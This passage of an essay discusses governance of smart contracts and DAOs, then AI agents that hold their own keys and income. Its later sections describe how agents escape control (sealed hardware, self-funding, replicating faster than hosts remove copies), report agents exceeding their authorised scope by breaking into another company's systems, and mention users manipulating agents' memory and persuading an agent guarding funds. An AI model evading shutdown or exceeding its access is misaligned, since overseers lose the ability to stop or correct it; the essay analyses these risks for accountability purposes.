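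Separating the powers is better. One key could halt the contract immediately without being able to move any money, and another could change the rules after a seven-day delay. If the emergency stop still saved 60%, the total would be $900,000. A halt also harms some users, because a borrower who cannot add collateral may lose her ether when the contract restarts, and a saver may be unable to withdraw money she needs for rent. The stop should therefore suspend auctions, give borrowers time to add collateral before auctions resume, and end automatically after a few days. The contract should also limit how often the keyholder can use the stop, since repeated halts could keep it frozen permanently.

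Designers can delay withdrawals too. At The DAO, the wait before anyone could spend ether from a child DAO gave Ethereum's developers time to respond. A one-day wait for very large withdrawals might catch many thefts, but it would also delay an honest saver who wants to get out during a crash.

An expiring key suits code that becomes safer with age. A key with a 0.5% risk of misuse and a 60% rate of recovery does more harm than good if the yearly risk of theft falls from 2% to below about 0.83%. The designer could have the key lapse after three years, by which time many people will have tried to break the contract. However, Buterin warned RAI's designers that attacks often come only years into a system's life, and an oracle can fail at any age. A key that lapses unless users vote to renew it would allow for this. If users lose interest, the key lapses and the contract becomes immutable, which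 may be a bad result if nobody is watching it any more.

Splitting a key means several people must sign before anyone can use it. Suppose five people hold parts and any three can act. If each has a 5% chance a year of turning dishonest or losing her part to a thief, the chance that at least three do so in the same year is only about 0.12%. That is far below the 1.2% limit, which a single holder with the same 5% risk would far exceed. The drawback is that a group is slower to act. If each holder is reachable nine times out of ten in an emergency, at least three will be available about 99% of the time, but if each is reachable only half the time, the figure falls to 50%.

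This arithmetic assumes the five holders fail independently. Five employees of one company use the same software, take orders from the same director and answer to the same courts. Oasis's key was split, but its design had a flaw the company had not noticed, and one court order was enough to get that flaw exploited. Holders in different countries with different employers would be harder to corrupt or coerce together, and users could see from the signatures on the public record which holders had agreed to each change.

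### Who bears the risk?

Because designers have these options, distrust of managers alone does not justify giving up every key. Some savers will still prefer a contract that nobody can control. If they understand the risk, can leave at any time and have other places to put their money, it is hard to see whom a designer wrongs by building one. The designer can also reduce the power that worries Kolber by capping deposits in the code, so that a fund with an undiscovered flaw cannot grow to $100 million.

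Their agreement does not justify risks to anyone else. Like an unstoppable contract, a landmine acts automatically on whoever triggers it, long after the person who laid it has left. People object to landmines mainly because the victims are so often farmers and children who had no part in the war. A contract that would foreseeably do serious harm to outsiders, such as a market for assassinations, would be wrong to release even if someone held a key that could stop it, and removing the key would make it worse.

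Tornado Cash falls between these cases. Its contracts were not used to steal money, but they made stolen money harder to recover, and so made theft more profitable. The developers could have kept a split key that let its holders refuse new deposits from known thieves, but not move ether already in the pool or see who owned it. A government might then have pressed the holders to refuse its critics' deposits as well. A critic who was refused would have kept her ether but lost her privacy, which is serious for someone the police are watching. She would still have risked less than with a key that could take everything, and the developers would have had some answer to the theft victims' complaints.

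## Can moral limits be written into the code?

A designer who distrusts key-holders but wants to prevent harm might try to write moral limits into the contract. The idea is about as old as DAOs. In *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics*, Larimer (2018) dates his first article on it to September 2013, a week after Dan Larimer coined the term "decentralized autonomous corporation".

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics required robots to put human safety before everything else. *The Three Laws of DACs* adapts the idea to corporations, which must obey their published rules, must not change them without their stakeholders' consent, and must protect their own existence if this doesn't conflict with the other two laws. A smart contract can largely follow these laws because it runs as written. But the laws don't mention harm to anyone, so an assassination market could obey all three.

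### Rules, examples and mixtures

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave morally. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, distinguishes top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches.

In a top-down system, designers turn a moral theory into rules. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) gives Kant's categorical imperative and Aquinas's doctrine of double effect as examples of theories that designers have tried to formalise. This approach lets designers use principles that philosophers have criticised and improved for centuries, but the resulting systems adapt poorly to new situations.

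A bottom-up system learns from examples that people have labelled right or wrong. *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) describes one such program, GenEth, as learning ethical principles from particular dilemmas. Hybrid systems combine the two approaches. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), for instance, concerns software that matches kidney donors with patients. In its method, members of the public say which features of a case matter morally, so that the programmers don't have to choose them alone. The paper recommends this for narrow fields where the morally relevant features are clear.

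According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), top-down ethics suits programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules, while bottom-up ethics suits statistical and learning methods. Smart contracts are the first kind of program, but they can apply a rule only if every term in it corresponds to something recorded on the blockchain or reported by an oracle. A contract can easily follow the rule "Cancel any auction with a single bidder". It can't apply the doctrine of double effect, because that depends on whether someone intended a harm or merely foresaw it, and the blockchain doesn't record intentions. A rule against selling the collateral of borrowers in hospital would need an oracle for hospital admissions, and few patients would want their admissions reported.

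Learned values are harder to put in a contract. Every computer on the network repeats each calculation, so running a large trained model there would be extremely expensive. The model could run elsewhere and send its answers through an oracle, but then the contract would only carry out a decision made outside it.

Hybrids suit contracts better. The designers of the lending DAO could show people the records of 500 past auctions, ask which were unfair, and use a learning program to look for a pattern in the answers. Perhaps people mostly objected when there were fewer than three bidders and network fees were over five times their usual level. The designers could then write that pattern into the contract as an ordinary rule that anyone could read. The rule would still miss whatever the records left out, including the hospital.

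A smart contract can also limit a learning system from outside. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2024) describes a two-stage design by Basti and Vitiello, with automatic trading as an example. During training, the program maximises profit subject to ethical clauses, which might cover where the money comes from and where it goes. Before acting, it also uses formal logic to check whether the decision is permissible. The paper doesn't propose using a smart contract, but one could hold the money and refuse any trade that failed the check. Somebody would still have to define "clean money" in terms the contract could check, such as a list of addresses.

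*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes enforcement on a blockchain. Its scheme, ETHOS, would register AI agents worldwide, sort them into four tiers of risk and automate much of the monitoring. It would ban agents in the highest tier, which includes manipulative systems. A smart contract could block transactions with a banned agent, but it couldn't determine whether an agent was manipulative. The scheme sends disputes to blockchain courts, so it relies on human judgement for that task, which is the hardest part.

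### Principles borrowed from medicine

Tan and colleagues draw on medical ethics. Doctors in the West commonly work with four principles: justice, beneficence (doing good), avoiding harm and respect for the patient's autonomy. Tan and colleagues suggest that medicine uses broad principles because detailed rules would leave too little room for judgement in difficult cases. They tentatively propose five principles for DAOs: transparency, equity, immutability, prosocial purpose and respect for autonomy. They leave the definitions to future work.

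Equity roughly matches justice, and prosocial purpose matches beneficence. Nothing on the list matches the duty to avoid harm, which is surprising given the paper's concern about organ markets. Immutability has no counterpart in medical ethics. It lets users rely on the rules, so its value depends on what the rules are. At MakerDAO, it would have preserved auctions with no minimum bid.

The other principles conflict too. A public record of every payment is transparent but leaves users little privacy. A borrower may want to keep collateral worth only 110% of her loan, knowing that she could easily lose it. A designer who forbids this to protect inexperienced borrowers puts equity above the borrower's autonomy.

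A doctor can weigh such principles for each patient, but the designers of a fixed contract have to settle conflicts between them before they know the cases. Immutability is probably the easiest principle to limit, because designers can make some parts of a DAO immutable and leave others open to change, as Reflexer planned for RAI.

### A cap on prices

Tan and colleagues point out that if a DAO can encode business ethics, it can also encode price gouging. A price cap seems an easy moral limit to program because it needs only arithmetic.

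Imagine a DAO that sells drinking water from vending machines in a coastal town. Its contract buys ten-litre containers from a wholesaler for $8 and raises the price automatically when they sell quickly. To prevent gouging, the designers add a limit:

highest allowed price = 1.10 × average market price over the past 30 days

Each day an oracle reports what the town's shops charge for the same container. The average is $10, so the DAO can charge at most $11.

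A burst main cuts off the tap water, and people rush to the machines. The containers cost the DAO $8 as usual, but its pricing formula gives $25. The cap automatically holds the price at $11, without an official's order, so a family buying four containers pays $44 instead of $100. The low price may let the first few customers empty the machines. A limit of four containers each would be hard to enforce, because the contract identifies buyers by their wallets and one person can open many wallets.

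Some months later, a flood destroys the road into town. Boats can still bring water, but the wholesale price rises to $14, and shops start charging $15. At the capped price of $11, the DAO would lose $3 on every container, so it stops ordering and its machines stand empty. Each day of $15 prices raises the 30-day average by about 17 cents and the cap by about 18 cents. The cap was meant to protect thirsty people, but it stops the DAO from supplying them until it passes $14, after 17 days.

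Dishonest operators can get around the cap. They could charge $11 for the water and a $9 "machine access fee" through a second contract, so that the customer pays $20 while the price in the first contract stays within the cap. The designers could apply the cap to everything a customer pays, but the operators could then put five litres in each container instead of ten. The contract would not detect this because it records payments but not the amount of water supplied.

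Another way is to corrupt the price feed. If the oracle falsely reports $100 on one day and $10 on the other 29, the average becomes $13 and the cap $14.30. The designers could instead use the median, the middle value when the prices are put in order, because one false report would hardly move it. But the median also wouldn't move for the first 14 days of a real shortage.

They could also avoid using an oracle by averaging the contract's own past prices. This has a worse flaw, because each price the contract charges helps set the next cap. If people kept buying, a contract that charged the maximum every day would start at $11, reach $14 on the 45th day and pass $100 within a year without breaking the rule. After the flood, the contract would have to sell water at a loss for six weeks before it could cover its costs.

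### Bad data and real disagreement

The false report, the access fee and the half-filled container are failures of measurement. Anyone who supports the cap would agree that they defeat its purpose. Better data or a broader definition of "price" would help.

The flood is different because everyone in town may know that a container now costs $14 and still disagree about who should pay the extra $6. The DAO's owners could argue that customers should pay it, since otherwise no water will arrive. A customer with little money could answer that the DAO should first spend the profits it made in ordinary months. Others might want everyone to get one cheap container and pay full cost for any more.

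More data would settle only part of this. Suppose the designers let the contract charge the wholesale cost plus $2, which comes to $16 after the flood. They would need an oracle for the wholesaler's invoices, which the wholesaler might inflate, so they would still have a measurement problem. But the new formula also favours the owners, because buyers pay for any rise in the wholesale cost. The original rule also reflected a judgement about who should pay, though less visibly, since somebody chose 110% and not 105% or 150%.

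It helps to ask whether people would still object to a result if all the data were correct. If they wouldn't, an engineer may be able to fix the rule. If they would, somebody has to decide whose view of fairness the contract will follow, and the people the result harms should have some say.

### What a proof can show

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must always or never do. A test tries only particular inputs, but a proof covers all of them. For the water DAO, the specification might be that no customer pays more than 110% of the stored average. If the average is $10.05, the cap is $11.055, and a program that rounds to the nearest cent will charge $11.06, half a cent too much. A tester who tried only round numbers would miss this error, but it would make a proof impossible until the programmer made the contract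 round down.

The same method can find much larger errors. If The DAO's developers had tried to prove that no investor could withdraw more than her share, using an accurate model of how Ethereum handles payments, the proof would have failed and pointed to the flaw.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) argues that top-down ethical systems are generally easier to verify than bottom-up ones, because computer scientists have long experience of verifying programs that reason with symbols. Verifying a purely learned system gives only probabilities, which rest on strong assumptions. Existing methods can also verify explicit rules that a program has learned from examples. This is a point in favour of the hybrid for the lending DAO, since its designers could verify the final rule even though a learning program had suggested it.

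A proof takes the oracle's reports as given. A verified water contract would therefore charge $14.30 after the false report and leave the machines empty after the flood, because the specification requires both. Similarly, a proof that MakerDAO's auctions always sold to the highest recorded bidder would have been correct on 12 March 2020, even though the highest bid that day was sometimes zero.

Designers can put some moral requirements into a specification. They could require every auction to bring in at least half the market price, or forbid the contract to treat two borrowers differently because of their addresses. A proof can show that the code has these properties, but it can't show that half the market price is enough, because that depends on what borrowers deserve. Publishing the specification still helps people who can't follow the proof, because it commits the designers to a definite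 promise that users can object to before they send any money.

### Courts made of paid strangers

A person has to decide whether a "machine access fee" is part of the price of water, because the answer depends on what the fee is for and can't be calculated. Blockchain courts, the best known of which is Kleros, pay people to answer questions like this.

*Decentralized justice* (2023), a review written mostly by members of the Kleros Cooperative, explains how Kleros settles disputes. Anyone can apply to be a juror by depositing Kleros's own tokens, without proving who they are or what they know. Kleros draws jurors at random, and a larger deposit gives a better chance of being drawn. A smart contract holds the disputed money while the jurors read the evidence and vote, then pays the winner. Jurors can't see one another's votes until voting ends. The losing side can appeal to a larger panel,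 according to *Accord* (2026), which proposes a rival system.

*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) explains that if every juror received the same fee, anonymous jurors who don't care about the outcome could take it and vote at random without reading the evidence. Kleros therefore pays only the jurors who vote with the majority, and also gives them part of the minority's deposits.

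Suppose three jurors are deciding the dispute over the access fee. Each can earn a fee of $10 and risks $20 of her deposit. One juror's gain or loss then depends on the other two:

| How the other two vote | She votes for the customer | She votes for the DAO |
|---|---|---|
| **Both for the customer** | +$10 | −$20 |
| **One for each side** | +$25 | +$25 |
| **Both for the DAO** | −$20 | +$10 |

A Kleros juror does best by voting as she expects the other jurors to vote. This relies on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people who have to meet in New York but can't communicate may both go to Times Square at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, and Kleros's designers expect the honest and fair answer to be the focal point for jurors.

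Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel, in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, doubt this. They argue that if a dispute had an obvious answer, the parties would probably have settled it themselves. Jurors can also converge on a shared prejudice, and the payments reward them for it. In their view, judging means weighing reasons, so a juror who predicts the majority isn't judging, even if she gets the right answer. Responding to an earlier critic in Cyberjustice's *Kleros*, Kleros maintains that the questions typically put to its jurors have enough moral or legal context for them to tell which option seems fairer.

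That answer is convincing for simple questions. Most jurors would probably see that a compulsory $9 fee is part of the price, and would expect others to see it too. The answer is less convincing in the flood case, where a juror's guess about the majority might depend on whether she thinks most jurors are investors.

*Accord* assumes that jurors reach their views independently and are right more often than not. If each juror has a 70% chance of being right, a panel of three is right 78% of the time and a panel of seven 87%. But if a common misconception cuts each juror's chance to 40%, the figures fall to 35% and 29%, so an appeal to a larger panel makes a wrong verdict more likely.

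Someone could also bribe the jurors by promising $40 to any juror who votes for the DAO, payable only if the DAO loses. In the table, a juror who voted for the DAO against two others would then gain $20 instead of losing $20. Whatever the others did, each juror would do at least as well by voting for the DAO. If all three did so, the DAO would win and the briber would pay nothing. According to the Kleros review, the briber needs a much larger budget when majority jurors share the losers' deposits, as at Kleros, than when they receive a fixed reward.

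Wealth also matters, because someone with many tokens can hold several seats on a panel. The review acknowledges that people could even become jurors in their own disputes by using separate wallets. The risk is greater at UMA, which settles disputed bets for the prediction market Polymarket, because its token-holders vote in proportion to the tokens they own. *Accord* describes a case from March 2025 in which one holder swung a vote with $7 million at stake.

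### What is known about the verdicts

By 2023 Kleros had decided over 1,500 disputes, while rivals such as Aragon Court had handled far fewer and were no longer actively maintained. Kleros's cases have included claims about American deaths from COVID and about who won the 2020 presidential election.

There is little evidence on how often the jurors are right. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) pointed out that nobody had studied Kleros's error rate, so the claim that jurors converged on the truth was only a conjecture. The 2023 review mentions experiments on an early version of Kleros, but these tested resistance to bribes and takeovers, and the review gives no accuracy figures. A large number of completed cases shows only that people use the court. Researchers could give the same cases to Kleros jurors and experienced arbitrators and compare the results,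 although this would measure how often the two groups agree, not whether their verdicts are just.

Professional arbitrators also have a reputation to protect, as *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) points out, whereas the jurors in these courts may be untrained and have only the payments to keep them careful. Kleros can work alongside professionals. In a Mexican tenancy dispute in 2020, the parties agreed that their arbitrator would send the case to Kleros and turn its verdict into a formal award. A court then enforced the award for the landlord. The tenant hadn't objected, so the case doesn't show what a judge would do if someone challenged the method.

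Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Decentralised Justice*, see Kleros as a hybrid in which code runs the procedure and people still decide the substance. They acknowledge that automatic enforcement leaves less room for mercy or for adjusting a result to its context. Their view of Kleros is more generous than Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel's, and probably closer to what happens in easy cases, where the simplest way to predict how other honest jurors will vote is to read the evidence and form an opinion.

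Jurors in such courts can do things a DAO's contracts cannot, such as recognise a disguised fee or read a letter from a borrower's hospital. But they can choose only between the outcomes on the ballot, and their ruling can change what an immutable contract does only if its designers provided for that before release. If the ballot offers just "sell" and "don't sell", jurors who think the borrower deserves another week cannot give it to her.

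## What changes when an AI model makes the decisions?

An AI model running a lending DAO's auctions could read a letter from a borrower's hospital and give her another week to repay, even if no rule or vote provided for it. But nobody can predict what the model will do, and if it also controls its own money, perhaps nobody can stop it.

### A formula and an aim

Anyone could have calculated a year earlier that if a borrower owed $12,000 against 10 ether and the price of ether fell to $1,750, the lending contract would auction the collateral.

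Suppose the designers instead tell a language model to protect savers' money and treat borrowers fairly. The model has to interpret "fairly" and choose how to act. It might wait a week, or sell only two ether. That sale would bring in $3,500 and cut the debt to $8,500. The borrower would keep eight ether, worth $14,000, and the ratio would rise to 1.65. The designers could also have written a rule for partial sales, but only if they had thought of it.

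The designers cannot list what the model will do with every letter. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same letter might win a delay one day and not the next. Switching off the randomness makes the answers repeatable, but the designers still have to run the model to learn each answer, and a slightly different letter might get a different one. In *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that each generation of automation can do more and is harder to verify. Engineers can prove that a rule-based bot meets its specification, but current methods cannot do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by present standards.

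A contract can limit what the model does, for instance by refusing any delay longer than seven days. The designers then know roughly the worst the model can do, though not which borrowers will get a delay. But these limits work only while the contract holds the money, and some developers have given the model the private keys to the funds.

### Sealed hardware, keys and an income

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks. Usually the developer keeps a copy of its passwords and rents the computer it runs on, and so can take over at any time. A sovereign agent holds its own keys and funds, so even its deployer cannot take control of it.

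To build one, a developer runs the program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip whose contents the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The program generates its key there, so no person has a copy. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, which outsiders can compare with the published code. Somebody still has to read that code to find out whether it contains a back door.

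*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an AI agent called tee_hee_he. Sealed Intel hardware generated its Ethereum key and its login for the social media site X, so no developer could act as the agent during the run. A timed release let people recover the credentials later. Designers can therefore put a time limit on an agent's independence, as they can on an upgrade key.

The agent also needs an income to pay for computing. According to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), services such as Venice.ai already sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) explains that cryptocurrency suits agents because banks ask for identity documents that no program has, and because a card processor's minimum fee of about $0.30 makes it pointless to charge a tenth of a cent for a single answer from a model.

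A wallet alone doesn't make an agent independent. If the developer has a copy of the key or can switch off the computer, the wallet only automates payments, as a standing order at a bank does, and the developer keeps control. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) give other reasons for caution in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. They judge that AI and crypto are still at a very early stage of meaningful integration, and note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". They still take unstoppable agents seriously as a danger that needs research.

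In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) distinguish autonomy (acting without continuous direction) from sovereignty (no single party can end the system's operation). An agent on a rented cloud server may have a great deal of autonomy but no sovereignty. A blockchain program with rigid rules, such as Liquity's first version, can have sovereignty but little autonomy. Sovereignty comes in degrees because an agent depends on several layers of technology that people run.

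| What the agent relies on | Who provides it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| **AI model** | The developers who trained it, or a service that runs it | Stop selling access, though they cannot recall a copy that others have downloaded |
| **Computers** | Hosts who rent out machines | Switch a machine off, though the agent may move to another |
| **Sealed hardware** | Chip makers such as Intel and Nvidia | Sell chips with flaws, or stop vouching for a chip |
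| **Blockchain** | Its operators | Rewrite the record if enough of them agree |
| **Customers and publicity** | Exchanges and social media companies | Close the agent's account |

Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen by asking for it on social media. A token that its fans launched was briefly worth $1 billion in total. But X could have cut the chatbot off from its audience at any time by suspending its account.

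### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out sealed hardware, tried to go further with Spore.fun. They launched it on 25 December 2024 with the rule that only AI may create AI. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) collected 17,214 posts by the original agent over about four months, traced blockchain transactions and interviewed the developers.

Each agent is a language model with a memory and a wallet, running in sealed hardware. It first issues a meme coin, a token that people buy mainly to speculate, and promotes it on X. Money from the token pays for the agent's computing. If the tokens reach a total value of $500,000, the program creates successors by copying the agent's settings with random changes, for example to how often it posts. If they don't within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down and its remaining money goes to a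 common treasury.

The tokens' total value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so it overstates what buyers have paid. With a billion tokens, one sale at a twentieth of a cent per token would put the total at $500,000. The agents relied on speculators' enthusiasm and did not have to sell a useful service.

The original agent produced two successors, Adam and Eve, and later generations had six, four and one. By May 2025 all 13 descendants had stopped, and only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

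People interfered from the start and influenced every generation of agents, despite the slogan of AI created only by AI. Traders called snipers, many of them using bots, watched the agents' public wallets and bought up each new token as soon as it appeared, which left little for ordinary buyers. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to stop them. Other users found that the agent stored every reply it received, so they repeated an insult until the agent started using it too. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) adds that holders of a parent's tokens voted on the traits of its successors.

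The AI agents Adam and Eve had identical code. After they had spent about two weeks in different conversations, a developer proposed letting the public contribute traits to their successors. Adam posted against the idea and Eve posted in favour of it. Hu and Rong attribute this to the agents' different memories and the randomness of language models, not to conscious intention. A developer could not have predicted from the code alone which agent would support the proposal.

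It is unclear whether the developers could have stopped the agents. The 2025 study mentions a "kill switch" with which they could end any agent, but in 2026 Hu and Rong wrote that even the original developers could not do so. The developers may have removed the switch by then, or the later paper may describe the design rather than the system as built. They have to answer for releasing a harmful agent, and also for letting it run if they had a switch.

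The study also asks who is responsible when people lose money on a token issued by an agent's grandchild. In this case, the developers seem fairly clearly responsible. They wrote the rule that made every agent sell speculative tokens or shut down, so they could foresee that some buyers would lose money, whatever each agent posted.

### How independent can an agent become?

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) focus less on sealed chips and more on money and copies. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and spending resources, and that plans and acts online without needing continued human involvement. They describe four levels.

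| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Carry out long tasks with tools that a sponsor pays for | The sponsor switches it off |
| **2** | Earn enough to cover its own costs | The host shuts down its machine or account |
| **3** | Set up copies of itself on new machines | Hosts remove copies faster than it makes them |
| **4** | Change its own methods and code when conditions change | No single party can |

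An agent reaches the second level when

expected revenue ≥ cost of the model + tools + computers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent that earned that much using that model would have about $32 left for all its other costs, so it might just break even.

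The third level depends on whether the agent can set up copies faster than hosts remove them. For example, if an agent has 20 copies and hosts remove five a week, setting up six a week increases the total, while setting up only four leaves none after 20 weeks.

Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. Agents make small errors that build up over long jobs, and changes they make to their own code can break things that used to work. In one test they cite, agents completed only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard. That figure dates from 2025, and models have improved a good deal since. An agent would also need only one narrow kind of paid work, so Qu and colleagues regard self-sovereign agents as a near-term possibility.

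AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, notably when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hyperdimensional's commentary *on the loose* says the agents did not copy themselves elsewhere or try to buy replacement computing, and calls them rogue but not truly sovereign. An agent could also be sovereign and well behaved. The worst case is an agent that is both rogue and sovereign, and Qu and colleagues suggest this could happen without anyone planning it, because an agent rewarded for revenue may discover that spam or fraud earns more than honest work.

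A developer's responsibility for an AI agent depends partly on whether he shares in its revenue. He may let every copy of the agent keep what it earns, make all the copies use one wallet that he can also draw on, or have each copy send him part of its surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. A developer who collects a weekly payment from an agent can hardly deny any connection to it, even if he can no longer stop it. Qu and colleagues would let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds, and would keep people liable if they materially helped to release the agent or profited from it.

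### Advisers and delegates

In most DAOs, AI has a more modest role than making the decisions. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes tools that sort and summarise proposals and recommend how a particular kind of member should vote. Other tools flag proposals whose code does not match their description, which would help the many voters who cannot read code. Members using any of these tools still cast the votes themselves.

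Other agents act in members' place. The same paper mentions SingularityDAO, where agents trade automatically. It also mentions agents that write governance proposals and submit them to the blockchain. Members of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, have proposed personalised agents that would vote for them, according to *DAO-AI* (2025).

*DAO-AI* also tested its own AI voter on past proposals. Its simulated votes matched the final result about 93% of the time, and the paper presents it as a possible substitute for an average voter. How impressive that is depends on how often proposals pass. If 90% of them do, a program that always votes yes will match 90% of the results. Because the votes were simulated, no treasury depended on them and nobody had a reason to mislead the agent.

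Matching the majority is a doubtful aim. An agent that predicted MakerDAO's refusal to compensate its borrowers in 2020 would have counted as successful whether or not the refusal was fair. *DAO-AI* also reports that markets responded at least as well to the decisions its agent endorsed as to those that people had approved. But investors might also have welcomed MakerDAO's refusal, since compensation would have diluted their tokens.

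An AI adviser can become a delegate without anyone deciding that it should. A member who accepts every recommendation with one click has in practice handed over her vote, although she could take it back. But an agent that votes according to her written instructions and gives her three days to overrule it leaves her in charge, provided she checks its votes. A DAO could test whether members still decide for themselves by occasionally showing those who consent an obviously bad recommendation and counting how many follow it.

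AI delegates also concentrate power in a way that a count of wallets would not reveal. If 1,000 members use delegates built on the same model, a flaw in that model can decide the vote. These delegates all read the same proposal, so its author might sway all of them with one misleading sentence. The company that trained the model could have as much influence as a large token-holder without owning any tokens.

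### Foresight, moral reasons and many hands

Matthias's argument about learning machines applies to a model that reads letters, although it did not apply to the predictable lending contract. If the model misreads a letter and sells the ether of a borrower in hospital, its designers can truthfully say they could not have predicted that sale.

They could have predicted that it would misread some letters, so they must still answer for how much money they let it control and whether anyone could correct a mistake. The same goes for the insults at Spore.fun. A careful developer would have expected something similar, because years earlier users had taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to produce offensive posts within hours of its release. Developers are harder to blame on these grounds as an agent changes, because they had much less chance of foreseeing what a fourth-generation agent would do after months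 of conversations with strangers.

A model could be more sensitive to moral reasons than a contract. List's conditions for responsibility include judging right and wrong and having access to the relevant information, and a model can at least take into account that a borrower is ill. But a model that can consider a true letter can also be deceived by a forged one. Hu and Rong describe Freysa, an experiment in which an AI agent guarded a prize fund and people could get the money only by persuading it. A message can persuade a model without containing a good reason, so a borrower who writes well, or pays someone who does, may get more time than one who is sicker.

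Designers can test whether a model responds to reasons by sending it pairs of letters. It should treat two letters alike if they give the same facts in different words, and differently if only an important fact changes. A model that passes may satisfy the tracking condition for meaningful human control better than any fixed rule. But the tracing condition becomes harder to meet, because it requires somebody to understand what the system can do, and nobody understands a language model as well as a programmer can understand a short contract.

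Responsibility also spreads over more people. A lending contract involves an author, an auditor and an oracle operator, and an AI agent adds the model's developers, the hosts and the chip makers. Hu and Rong find that the parties at each layer have a legitimate reason not to answer for the layers above. For example, a cable company cannot inspect encrypted traffic, and a host cannot see what runs inside sealed hardware. They conclude that accountability "systematically evaporates".

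Whoever deploys an AI agent is responsible for what it does, even if the cable company that carries its traffic is not. The cable company has been compared to a highway authority, which is not accountable for where people drive. But drivers are accountable, and the deployer is in a similar position, since he chose the model, the hardware and the blockchain and then released the agent. The hosts who run the agents' machines also have a weaker excuse than it seems, because they are paid to run what they cannot inspect. Many of their customers have honest reasons for secrecy, such as protecting medical records. But a host who receives good evidence that a particular machine is running a fraud can switch it off, and he is to blame if he ignores the evidence.

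As with an immutable contract, the victims of an AI agent may never find the person who deployed it, or that person may be unable to stop it. If the deployer can't stop it, the agent may harm other people even while the deployer compensates the first victims.

### When the owner dies

Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagine what happens to such an agent after its owner dies. Their story is fictional, an example of speculative design, which invents objects from a possible future to start a discussion. Their main invention is a technical standard for Ethereum, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. The paper ends by asking readers whom they would name as heir to an agent they released today.

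An immutable lending contract and an AI agent can both outlive their authors. The contract keeps following the same rules, but the agent may keep adapting to whatever earns money, and no one is there to notice if it changes for the worse. Hu and Fangting compare such an agent to a domestic animal gone wild. Free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States because they are good hunters, not because anything is wrong with them. Unlike an animal that starves, an agent that runs out of money can start again decades later if somebody adds funds to its wallet.

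The paper then describes attacks on its own standard, with language models helping to write the moves of both attackers and defenders. In one, thieves bribe the people who certify deaths and inherit the agents of a woman who is still alive. In another, an heir's expected gain becomes a motive for murder. In the last, an agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf and inherits itself. These episodes show that such attacks are conceivable, but not how likely they are.

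If an AI agent could outlast its owner, her duty to supervise it includes deciding what happens to it after she dies. She could name an heir, but he may not want the job or understand the agent. Setting an end date is often better, and tee_hee_he's timer suggests that this is practical. If other people depend on the agent, as borrowers would if it ran a lending DAO, it should stop taking new business well before that date and give them time to leave.

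### Putting a name behind an agent

Several proposals would tie each agent to a person or organisation responsible for it. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents holds organisations legally accountable for what their agents do, and the US standards agency NIST has been working on how to identify and authorise agents.

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose identifying an AI agent by a fingerprint of its model, a record of how it normally behaves, a cryptographic key and a signed delegation from a human being. The fingerprint and the record would reveal whether somebody had secretly swapped the model for another. The delegation would set limits on what the agent may do. For example, a woman might authorise her agent to spend up to $50,000 before 31 December, and a lending DAO could check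 this before dealing with it. She could not later deny having signed, but her signature would not show that she could stop the agent. An agent without a signed delegation could also still trade with anyone who doesn't ask for one.

Xu, by contrast, wants agents to have their own identities and no human sponsor. He argues that people cannot oversee millions of agents by hand. He accepts that nobody can meaningfully shame, imprison or fine an agent, so he would make it stake its reputation. An agent that cheated would lose the record of good work on which its future business depended. But Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register identities freely and copy a model at negligible cost, in which case a dishonest agent could abandon a ruined identity and start again. Even an agent with a long record to protect could gain more from one large theft.

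Requiring a named person behind every agent would therefore protect the people who deal with agents, but it would reduce the owners' privacy. If a credential named the owner, anyone who read the public record could follow everything her agent bought and sold. A better credential would prove only that some verified person is responsible for the agent. Somebody would still have to verify that person, and Hu and Fangting list biometric enrolment, vouching by other people and state identity documents as ways to do so. A central register of faces or passports would attract thieves and governments seeking to monitor people, and people without identity documents could not use it.

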